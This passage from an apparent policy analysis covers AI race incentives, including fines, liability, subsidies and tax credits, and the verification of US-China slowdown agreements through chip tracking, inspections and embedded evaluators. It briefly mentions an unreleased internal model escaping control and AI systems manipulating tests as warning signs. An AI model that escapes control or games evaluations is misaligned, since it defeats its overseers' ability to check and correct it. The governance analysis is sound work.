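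Role-play exercises include some of what the small game leaves out, but they are less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play the United States, China and leading AI companies. The companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally, and usually cooperated only when a government forced them to. States that were losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, and the game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risk, so the findings are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would happen.

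Leaders may not respond to incentives the way ordinary people do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both the public and political elites, and found that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 cases. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad pattern but noticed that few of the experiments had affected either group. Elites responded differently in 43 percent of the cases where the public responded, and the public responded differently in 63 percent of the cases where elites responded.

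## Fines, liability, subsidies and the price of computing power

A fine above 2 made careful work the dominant choice for both laboratories in the two-laboratory example, provided that a laboratory that went fast always paid. If a regulator catches a racing laboratory with probability p and fines it F, the fine deters racing only when

pF > G,

where G is what the laboratory gains by racing. With a gain of 2 and a detection chance of one in four, the fine has to be above 8, which is the whole payoff of a lone racer. A fine between 4 and 8 would still leave one laboratory racing. Better inspection does the same work as a bigger fine.

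### When no fine is large enough

Bankruptcy limits fines just as it limits liability. If the most a laboratory can lose is 5, a fine of 20 deters it no more than a fine of 5 would, and the regulator has to catch it more than 40 percent of the time to deter it. Fines deter a company even less if it expects to go bankrupt anyway.

The prize may also be worth more than any realistic fine. If winning is worth $1 trillion and cutting corners raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, cutting corners gains it $100 billion on average. With a one in four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion. Confiscating the prize would work better, because the penalty would grow with the prize. If a court could take everything a cheating winner had won, careful work would be more profitable in this example whenever the chance of detection exceeded one in six, however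 large the prize. But courts might be unable to enforce such a penalty against a company that controlled a superintelligence.

Penalties imposed only after a disaster are also weak because the disaster may leave no company to pay them or court to enforce them. A fine for skipping a safety test avoids this problem because the regulator can impose it before any harm occurs.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed for frontier AI. Its formulas imply that three laboratories could keep to a common rule's pace if each lost about 2.7 percent of its remaining expected payoff for each month it finished ahead of that pace. A laboratory that raced at today's assumed speed would finish 51 months early and lose about three quarters of its payoff, far more than an ordinary regulatory fine would take.

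### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a laboratory pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can show that it was careless. The expected penalty then equals the expected harm, and no regulator has to work out in advance how dangerous each project is. If going fast raises a laboratory's chance of causing $100 billion of damage from 1 to 4 percent, it adds $3 billion to the expected bill. But a laboratory worth $20 billion would go bankrupt before paying the full damages, so its expected bill would rise by only $600 million. The expected bill is also smaller if victims can't prove which laboratory's system harmed them.

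Compulsory insurance can raise this limit and bring the payment forward. If the law required the same laboratory to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer would charge about $1 billion if the laboratory was careful and $4 billion if it was not, before adding the insurer's own costs and profit. A careless laboratory would pay the extra $3 billion up front, whether or not a disaster followed.

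Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell careful laboratories from careless ones. If it can't, it will charge both the same, and insurance will weaken the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers can go bankrupt too, and nobody can insure against human extinction. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far. That is reassuring about ordinary failures, but it is little evidence that the policies would cover a catastrophe.

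Ball (2025) proposes relief from liability as a reward for certification. Private bodies, under government authority and oversight, would certify frontier developers that opted in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so it would attract few developers in a country whose courts rarely hold them liable. The proposal also relies heavily on the certifiers, because a certified developer would no longer be liable for misuse that the certifiers failed to foresee.

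The effect of a fine can also depend on who pays it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. Larger fines for accidents make those companies invest more in safety, but the developer's own safety investment stays the same as long as they are investing. Fines also cut profits and may slow adoption, whereas subsidies raise safety and profits but cost public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so these results apply to failures like toxic output or bad advice.

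### Punishing the reckless or rewarding the careful

Racers can also apply incentives to each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues study this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Their version of the race game from the experiments has a prize so large that income along the way hardly matters. An unsafe racer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but if it wins, it has probability R of losing everything.

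A group of unsafe racers wins prizes s times as often as a safe group and keeps a share 1 − R of them. Unsafe racing is therefore better for the group if s(1 − R) > 1. But an unsafe racer also beats any safe one it meets, so imitation favours unsafe play over a wider range, until 3s(1 − R) falls below 1. For s = 1.5, this gives three cases:

- Below a risk of 33 percent, unsafe play spreads, and the racers as a group are better off for it.
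- Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads although the group would do better if everyone were safe.
- Above 78 percent, safe play spreads without any help.

Intervention is needed only in the middle range of risk. Han and colleagues consider safe racers who slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them or refusing to share research with them, and who lose some speed themselves. If both sides lose equal amounts of speed, imitation favours the punishers over unsafe racers above a certain level of risk. By their formula, this threshold is 67 percent if punishment halves the unsafe racer's speed and 33 percent if it stops that racer altogether. In the second case the punisher stops too, so neither reaches the prize.

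Safe racers could instead help other safe racers go faster. Such rewards improve matters only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, while punishment can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. At a risk of 75 percent, with the giver's or punisher's loss and the effect on the other racer both set at 1, unsafe racers made up 34 percent of the population under punishment and 90 percent under rewards. Rewards did better when they slowed the giver more but had a much larger effect. With a loss of 1.5 and an effect of 3, the unsafe share was 16 percent under rewards and 26 percent under punishment. Racers who give rewards always do worse than safe racers who accept them and give none, so rewards help safe play spread, but the rewarders almost disappear.

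Punishment can also do harm. At a risk of 25 percent, strong punishment that barely reduces the punisher's own payoff suppresses fast development that would have left the racers better off. Rewards do not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards safer while the risk is unknown, and recommend strong sanctions where it is clearly high.

That advice treats the racers' gains as society's gains. In the model, an unsafe winner that fails loses only its own winnings. If its failure also did as much damage to outsiders as the prize was worth, haste would benefit society only if the risk were below 17 percent, rather than 33 percent. If the damage were ten times the prize, the limit would be 3 percent. For a technology that could kill many people, punishing too little is a much worse mistake than punishing too much, so uncertainty about the risk is a reason for sanctions.

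### Punishing only those who promised

A regulator that doesn't know how large the risk is might let the racers choose whether to commit to safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two racers who can each sign a pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and only a signatory that breaks it is punished. Most of the strategies that sign are committed to safety only conditionally, and go fast if the other racer refuses to sign.

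When the risk is low, most racers openly refuse to sign the pledge and develop quickly. At moderate risk, the most common strategy is to sign, keep the pledge and punish rivals who break it. When the risk is high, racers develop safely without a pledge. Letting racers choose whether to sign avoids over-regulation at low risk and produces safer behaviour than punishment alone in much of the middle range. But if punishment is weak, some racers sign and then cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

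In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory never does worse by signing. If both sign, an expected fine above 2 keeps them careful, and if either refuses, both race as they would have anyway.

A pledge is harder to make work with many racers. Any single racer could veto a pledge that lapsed whenever someone refused to sign, but if the pledge still bound those who signed, a racer who refused could compete against careful rivals. And where most of the harm falls on outsiders, the freedom to refuse protects the racers that a government would most want to restrain.

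### Cheaper computing power

Governments and cloud companies can also influence a race through the price of what the racers buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

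Safety means the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with computing power. The key number, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

A firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, and each firm's payoff is

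σq − (1 − σ)d − rX,

where σ is the chance that no firm causes one, d is what a disaster costs the firm, r is the price of computing power and X is the amount the firm buys.

When computing power gets cheaper for everyone, firms buy more for both uses. A firm that doubled both amounts would multiply its safety by 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that when firms are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 0.5, doubling both amounts would raise a firm's odds of avoiding disaster by 19 percent. At θ = 2, it would cut those odds by 29 percent, which would lower a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster to about 86 percent.

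A tax on computing power would have the opposite effect, so whether it made the race safer would also depend on θ. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources raise the risk only above the critical market size. Neither model supports a general rule that scarce computing power is safer.

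### Why helping one firm can make its rival reckless

Subsidising one firm's computing power improves its performance and lowers its rival's chance of winning. The rival can recover some of that chance by moving computing power from safety to performance. Since either firm can cause the disaster, the race as a whole may become more dangerous even if the subsidised firm spends more on safety. Export controls, which make chips more expensive for one side only, could provoke the same response.

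A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. If one firm's computing power is almost free and its rival's is not, the rival can hardly compete, so the subsidised firm can be careful without falling behind. The chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent as the price that firm pays for computing power approaches zero. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A firm that valued more powerful AI for its own sake would keep pushing performance even without a rival.

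Jensen and colleagues also ask which firm to subsidize, using examples where one firm is twice as productive at performance work and a subsidy halves the price of computing. When θ is low, subsidizing the weaker firm is safer, because subsidizing the stronger one widens the gap and the weaker firm cuts corners to keep up. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing only the stronger firm is best, because that firm no longer has to compete as hard. When θ is very high, the best policy is no subsidy.

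Even subsidising the more careful firm can backfire. If that firm expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, the subsidy may push the rival into taking more risks than the careful firm can offset. Subsidising the rival is then safer, since the rival is under less pressure and the careful firm won't respond by abandoning safety. If the firms instead disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the firm that thinks safety is harder, as long as the disagreement is large enough.

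Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by calculating equilibria for many combinations of parameter values, mostly with two firms, and did not prove that they hold in general. The patterns are a good reason to doubt that funding a responsible laboratory necessarily makes the race safer, but a government can't use them to decide which laboratory to fund.

### Certification or penalties?

A subsidy is less likely to backfire if a firm must pass a safety audit to receive it. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of Jensen's later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies: cheaper inputs for safety research only, a subsidy for firms that an outside auditor certifies as safe enough, and a penalty for firms that fail the audit. The second and third can be significantly more effective than the first, both in cost and in the safety they achieve. The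 auditor must judge how safe a firm will be after it receives the subsidy, because a firm that was careful before might not stay careful.

Real audits make mistakes. If 90 percent of careful laboratories pass an audit and 30 percent of fast ones also pass, being careful raises a laboratory's chance of passing by 60 percentage points. To outweigh a gain of 2 from racing, the reward for passing or the penalty for failing must exceed 2/0.6, or about 3.3.

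| | Reward for passing | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Average effect on a careful laboratory | Receives 3 | Pays 0.33 |
| What limits it | The public budget | What the laboratory can pay |

If 60 percent of fast laboratories passed, the minimum would double to 6.7. If careful and fast laboratories passed equally often, no reward or penalty would change their behaviour.

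The penalty is much cheaper for the public, and the laboratories might accept it. Two careful laboratories that each pay 0.33 on average still get about 5.7, compared with 3 if both race. *Roles for third parties* adds that firms may even prefer harsher penalties if these are needed to keep their competitors from cheating. Rewards have an advantage where laboratories are too poor to pay a deterrent fine, or where a legislature will not pass one.

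### Tax credits for safety research

Penalties are politically difficult in the United States in 2026 because policymakers resist rules that would bind only American companies while China races ahead. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code instead. They say that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the laboratories keep the rewards while society bears the worst risks. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

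Their plan offers one tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, describes additional tax surcharges for preventable safety risks.

A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) made a more specific proposal, a 25 percent tax credit for investment in AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year and publish its findings, as Axios (2025) reported.

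These credits are attractive mainly because they leave capability research as profitable as before, but for the same reason, racing probably remains the best reply. In the two-laboratory example, a careful laboratory gives up a payoff of 2, of which perhaps 0.4 is spending on safety and 1.6 is the loss from falling behind its rival. A 25 percent credit on the safety spending would return 0.1, so the laboratory would still gain 1.9 by racing.

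Even compulsory safety research has a limited effect if nothing restrains speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The laboratories put all their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

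Credits for customers increase the prize itself, so they could be more powerful. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a 10 percent tax credit on the use of certified AI systems. If a careful laboratory's payoff of 6 were all revenue and the whole benefit reached it, the credit would add 0.6, still well short of 2. One advantage over a research credit is that foreign developers would also want certification in order to sell to Americans. Arbel points to Asian manufacturers that redesigned appliances, cars and solar panels to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

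Charging the racers is another way to fund safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would draw on the gains from the race to fund faster learning about safety. However, a laboratory would benefit from shared safety research whether or not it paid, so it may prefer to let its rivals contribute unless their payments depend on its own.

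### Paying for something nobody can measure

Arbel models the research credit on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. He argues that drug companies already had money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks AI laboratories have the same problem, and cites OpenAI, which publicly committed 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team that ended up with 1 or 2 percent.

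But a regulator can tell whether a company has produced an approved drug, and AI safety has no comparable test. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as safety work. He doubts that laboratories would go to much trouble to divert modest subsidies into capability research, which they already have good reason to fund. That seems right, but they could still claim the subsidy for work they would have done anyway, and the public would then pay for no additional safety.

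The ZEW research institute recommends paying companies for reaching safety milestones rather than for how much they spend, and compares these payments to governments' advance commitments to buy vaccines. This would avoid rewarding relabelled research, but somebody would have to define a milestone that a company could not reach just by making its model more capable. Narotzki also mentions that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge such claims, and that companies could move abroad to escape penalties.

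The case for subsidies is strongest where a discovery helps everyone. A laboratory that publishes a better way to detect deception in AI systems pays for the research, while its rivals can use the method for free. The laboratory gains less than society does, so without support it will do too little of this work even if nobody is racing. A requirement to publish makes sense for the same reason.

Arbel presents these incentives as a complement to mandates, useful while Congress is unlikely to pass any. They could fund the tests and auditors that a later law would need, and established good practice could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. He sees little downside. That is true of research on better tests but less obvious for certificates based on poor tests, because customers might trust a certified system too much and its developer might find it easier to resist stricter rules.

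## Monitoring and verification

Fines, audits and threats to race again work only if somebody notices when a laboratory speeds up. In the repeated two-laboratory game, each laboratory learned at the end of every year what the other had done. Suppose instead that a laboratory can go fast for T years before its rival finds out, and that the rival can't work it out from its own results. The cheat gets 8 a year before detection and 3 a year afterwards, so keeping to the rule is at least as good as breaking it if δᵀ ≥ 0.4. The laboratories can therefore sustain restraint with a detection delay of up to eight years at δ = 0.9, two years at δ = 0.7 and one year at δ = 0.5.

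The detection lag is the time between a breach and its discovery by the others. The simple game probably understates the harm of long lags, because a laboratory that cheats in it keeps no advantage once its rival responds, whereas a real laboratory would keep its lead.

### How long can a breach stay hidden?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add hidden progress to their model of two firms that either race or keep pace with safety research. A firm keeps its new model secret for a time L before selling it. The new model earns money, creates danger and reveals the firm's progress to its rival only once it is on sale. Both firms follow a grim trigger strategy, racing forever once they see a sign of cheating.

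A firm that secretly races gets a head start. Its rival notices when the first product of the faster research appears, and starts racing, but the rival's own faster research takes another L to reach the market. Let s be the time since the cheat's first such release, and Λ(s) the hazard that has built up by then. Per unit of initial profit, cheating is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

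The first integral covers the period when the rival is still releasing models it developed at the slow pace. The second covers the race that follows. The cheat earns more in that race than it would in a level race because it permanently keeps its lead of (1 − g)L.

With a constant hazard λ, this simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. In the earlier worked example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5, λ = 0.9), a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, the same as an open race, and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.400. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the longest lag at which pacing survives, L*, is about 0.61 units of time.

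One unit in that example was ten years, so the limit is about six years. By then the cheat would have a lead large enough to earn 2.5 times as much as its rival. The limit depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

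In the earlier example, monitoring makes a difference only between the two cutoffs, 5 and 10 percent a year. Below 5 percent, both firms prefer to race, and above 10 percent, neither needs a threat to keep it from racing. Monitoring matters most just above 5 percent, where a firm loses little by cheating.

None of these lags is a forecast for frontier AI. Inspectors have to work faster when the industry moves faster. If one unit were a year instead of ten, with every rate ten times as high, the limit would be about seven months in the main example and about one month in the 6 percent row. Even with a short lag, the firms may not show restraint, because both firms racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

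A hidden model may do harm even before its release. If a company uses it internally, the model could escape control or speed up the company's research. The risk of losing control makes cheating less attractive to the company, but the prospect of faster research makes it more attractive.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most care when they know no team's capability, including their own. This finding may not apply to monitoring an agreement, because the teams in their model have made no agreement. They learn how capable a rival is before making their only choice about safety, so they cannot respond to what the rival then does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has broken an agreement and can then change its own behaviour.

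Suppose two bitter rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model know each other's capability and promise complete safety, and one is ahead by 0.3. The team behind can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of 0. If the leader learns of this only after the race, the promise gives it no protection. If the leader sees the cut in time to match it, the leader stays 0.3 ahead and still wins, so the team behind gains nothing by cheating and both teams stay completely safe.

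The two results concern different facts. Knowing a rival's level can start a scramble when the race is close, whereas being able to detect a breach can deter it. Inspectors would often learn both, since checking that a model is below an agreed limit usually shows how far below it is. They could, however, report only whether a laboratory has kept to the limit.

Hiding capability levels may not be worth the trouble, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found openness riskier only when small leads nearly decide the race. They also give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations, but the project favoured speed, partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said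 he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, which treats stopping as permanent, gives an example with a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If news of a stop takes three years on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which they race to disaster. If it takes eighteen months, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because the wait for proof that the rival has stopped is now short enough to be tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will follow soon enough. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore make things worse even where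 larger ones would help, at least between rivals who have little trust in each other.

### What could inspectors check?

A slowdown agreement might limit the size of training runs, the number of chips in use, or the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own. Checking the first two depends largely on physical equipment, while checking the third requires access to what happens inside a laboratory. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes unilateral methods from bilateral ones. A country can photograph a rival's data centres without permission, but it needs consent to interview the rival's researchers.

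The times in this table are rough judgements, and the last three rows assume that the inspected side cooperates.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What they can miss | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Roughly where registered chips are | Smuggled or older chips, and what any chip is doing | Within days, if chips report regularly |
| Power use and satellite images | Where large data centres are and when they grow | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the work | Months before a large site opens |
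| Data-centre visits | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Undeclared sites, and work done between visits | At the next visit |
| Staff interviews | What researchers are trying to do | Projects known only to a few loyal people | At the next interview, or sooner if someone comes forward |
| Training records and work logs | Which models a laboratory trains, how, and with how much computing power | Work that nobody logged, or that someone disguised | Within days, with live access |

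The first method already exists in a basic form. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a tracking tool that covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the location requirement for cloud companies outside the United States will start. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip has left the country, which is what enforcing an export control requires, but not which building it is in.

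Large sites are hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI publicly tracks 96 of the largest AI sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) shows that 76 of them were operating and 20 were under construction on 18 November 2026. The list does not cover every data centre, and a government trying to cheat would presumably avoid building one of the largest.

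Counting chips from the factory onwards would help inspectors find the smaller sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each country declares. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so the total should be fairly reliable. But even if inspectors could account for 98 percent of 10 million chips, 200,000 would still be missing, and some of those would be broken or resold.

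The same article argues that the main check should be what it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could question staff, look first at the jobs using the most computing power, and use AI systems to search the logs for possible violations. They could then enforce rules that satellites can't check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. The AI Frontiers article argues that this is possible now because companies already keep most of the records. However, inspectors who rely on those records see only what a company has logged.

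Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, are more cautious than AI Frontiers. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, covers verification by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure. They consider these approaches complementary and the methods unevenly developed, and they call for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. An agreement could start with inspectors and add technical methods later, but no one has yet shown that inspectors alone could catch a state determined to cheat.

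Combining methods can greatly shorten the lag in detecting a breach. If a monthly check has a 20 percent chance of catching a breach, detection takes five months on average, and the breach has a 7 percent chance of going undetected for a year. Adding a second, independent check of the same quality cuts the average to under three months and the chance of going undetected for a year to 0.5 percent. But the checks are not independent if the same government can falsify the records, coach the staff and hide the chips.

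False alarms are also a problem. If monthly inspections wrongly report a breach 1 percent of the time, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. If each side has threatened to race forever after the first breach, a false alarm could end an agreement that both had kept. Governments would need time to investigate before responding, which adds to the detection lag.

### Inspection can give away secrets

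Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may help its rival attack or overtake it. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the two world wars, and the Cold War.

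In the two-laboratory game, suppose that inspection lowers each laboratory's payoff by c a year through lost secrets, and stops if the agreement breaks down. Mutual restraint then yields 6 − c a year instead of 6. If inspectors catch a breach within a year, restraint lasts only when δ ≥ 2/(5 − c). The required δ rises from 0.4 at c = 0 to 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.67 at c = 2. At c = 3, the agreement yields no more than a race, so it fails however patient the laboratories are. Closer inspection shortens the detection lag but tends to raise c, so an agreement needs a level of inspection that keeps both low enough.

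Monitoring AI may be harder than monitoring missiles because, unlike counting warheads, reading a laboratory's code may teach an inspector how to build its next model. Maps of data centres could help a rival sabotage them. A state may also want to hide its capabilities to bargain better. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states prefer to keep their capabilities private for this reason, even when it makes war more likely.

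AI Frontiers replies that inspection would reveal little that a determined state couldn't steal anyway. Researchers move between companies and share discoveries on internal message boards, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This is a fair point about laboratories' present security, but it is weaker in the long term, because a laboratory that had to admit foreign inspectors could no longer protect itself by improving its security. A leader with a large advantage would also have more to lose from inspection than its rival. The loss might still be tolerable, since in Stafford and Trager's bargain the leader shares older discoveries to keep the laggard from racing.

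Technology might narrow the conflict between verification and secrecy by proving that a computer has kept to a limit without revealing its work. AI Frontiers accepts that near-term versions are not yet reliable against a state, which might fake a chip's workload, extract its secret keys or alter its memory with a laser. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements, but warns that cooperation between rivals has risks. Testing a method together gives both sides a reason to believe its results, though it may also teach them how to defeat it.

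### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders already have inside access to American laboratories. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

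A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with three evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) and with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In September, Fudenberg and Koh had suggested that METR-style evaluators could shorten the detection lag by reporting on models before release. The new arrangements only partly achieve this, because the evaluators can see unreleased work but rivals learn only what the evaluators publish. If a company can redact a model's capabilities as confidential, its rivals may be no better informed than before, and any delay in publication lengthens the lag. Both companies also chose their evaluators and the terms, whereas a bank cannot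 refuse the examiners its regulators send.

The arrangements are even less useful between countries. Wagman, who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, observes that evaluators inside companies solve a problem within the laboratory, not between strategic rivals. China's government would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit that said American companies had slowed down, and it has no inspectors of its own in those companies.

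### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman nevertheless thinks that a pact between the United States and China is possible, because it would need verification rather than trust. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that keeping the agreement is in each side's interest. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when those signs appear, without having to agree on a permanent speed limit. Her examples of warning signs include unusual growth in computing use, AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, and AI systems becoming better at manipulating tests.

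The repeated two-laboratory game supports her on one point: restraint can last even when detection is far from certain. Suppose a laboratory that cheats has a probability p of being caught each year, and getting caught leads to a permanent race. Restraint then lasts if p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ). At δ = 0.9, a 7.4 percent chance of detection each year is enough.

Inspection must be much more reliable if a cheater might win the race before being caught. If each undetected year also brought a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 20 every year afterwards, p would have to be at least about 37 percent. Wagman's argument is therefore strongest for a race in which nobody can quickly gain a decisive advantage. If superintelligence would give its owner permanent dominance, as some advocates of racing believe, the prize would be larger and inspection would have to be even more reliable.

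Monitoring is also difficult because progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms, which leave few physical traces. A new training method may fit in a small file or in one researcher's memory. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a secret project needs. If they halved that requirement every year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, its power use would fall from 150 megawatts to less than 5, which is easy to hide among ordinary data centres. A limit on the size of training runs would have to fall every year to restrain capability by the same amount, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

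This objection is more serious for a long agreement than for a short one. In the first year or two, a competitive secret project would probably still need many chips. Researchers also have to test new methods, which takes computing power and usually involves colleagues who might talk. Most of Wagman's warning signs concern what happens inside a laboratory, so inspectors would need the kind of access that AI Frontiers proposes.

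Staff interviews will become less useful if AI systems do more of the research, since fewer people will know what a laboratory has discovered. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors monitor how much computing power a company gives its own AI agents. A sharp rise would be a good reason to ask questions, but inspectors would see it only at laboratories the country had declared.

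## Treaties on dangerous technologies

Inspectors can report that a state has broken an agreement, but no world government exists to punish it. States can also refuse to sign. A treaty therefore lasts only if each state does better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) calls such a treaty self-enforcing and works out how many members it can keep.

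### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Barrett's model has N identical countries, each of which can cooperate, for example by giving up a harmful chemical, or carry on as before. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that cooperates loses an amount c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. Since c is larger than b but smaller than bN, no country gains by cooperating alone, but all of them would gain if everyone cooperated.

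Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose together what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses for itself. Barrett assumes for now that signatories keep their word, so the treaty can fail only because too few countries sign. If k countries sign, each gets bk − c from cooperating, so they cooperate only if k is more than c/b. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition.

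Suppose there are five countries, with b = 3 and c = 4. Then c/b is 1.33, so two countries sign and get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. A third country would get 5 instead of 6 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the two members left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing, so neither leaves. If all five cooperated, each would get 11.

A treaty among all five countries fails because nobody would punish a country for leaving it. The remaining four would keep cooperating, since they would still get 8 each by doing so and nothing by abandoning the treaty, and the country that left would get 12 instead of 11. A threat to abandon the treaty is credible only when members gain so little from it that a single departure makes it worthless to them.

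The next table applies the same formulas to 150 countries with b = 1. The last row is one of Barrett's own examples.

| Cost of cooperating | Countries that sign | Gain per signatory | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 444 | 22,200 |
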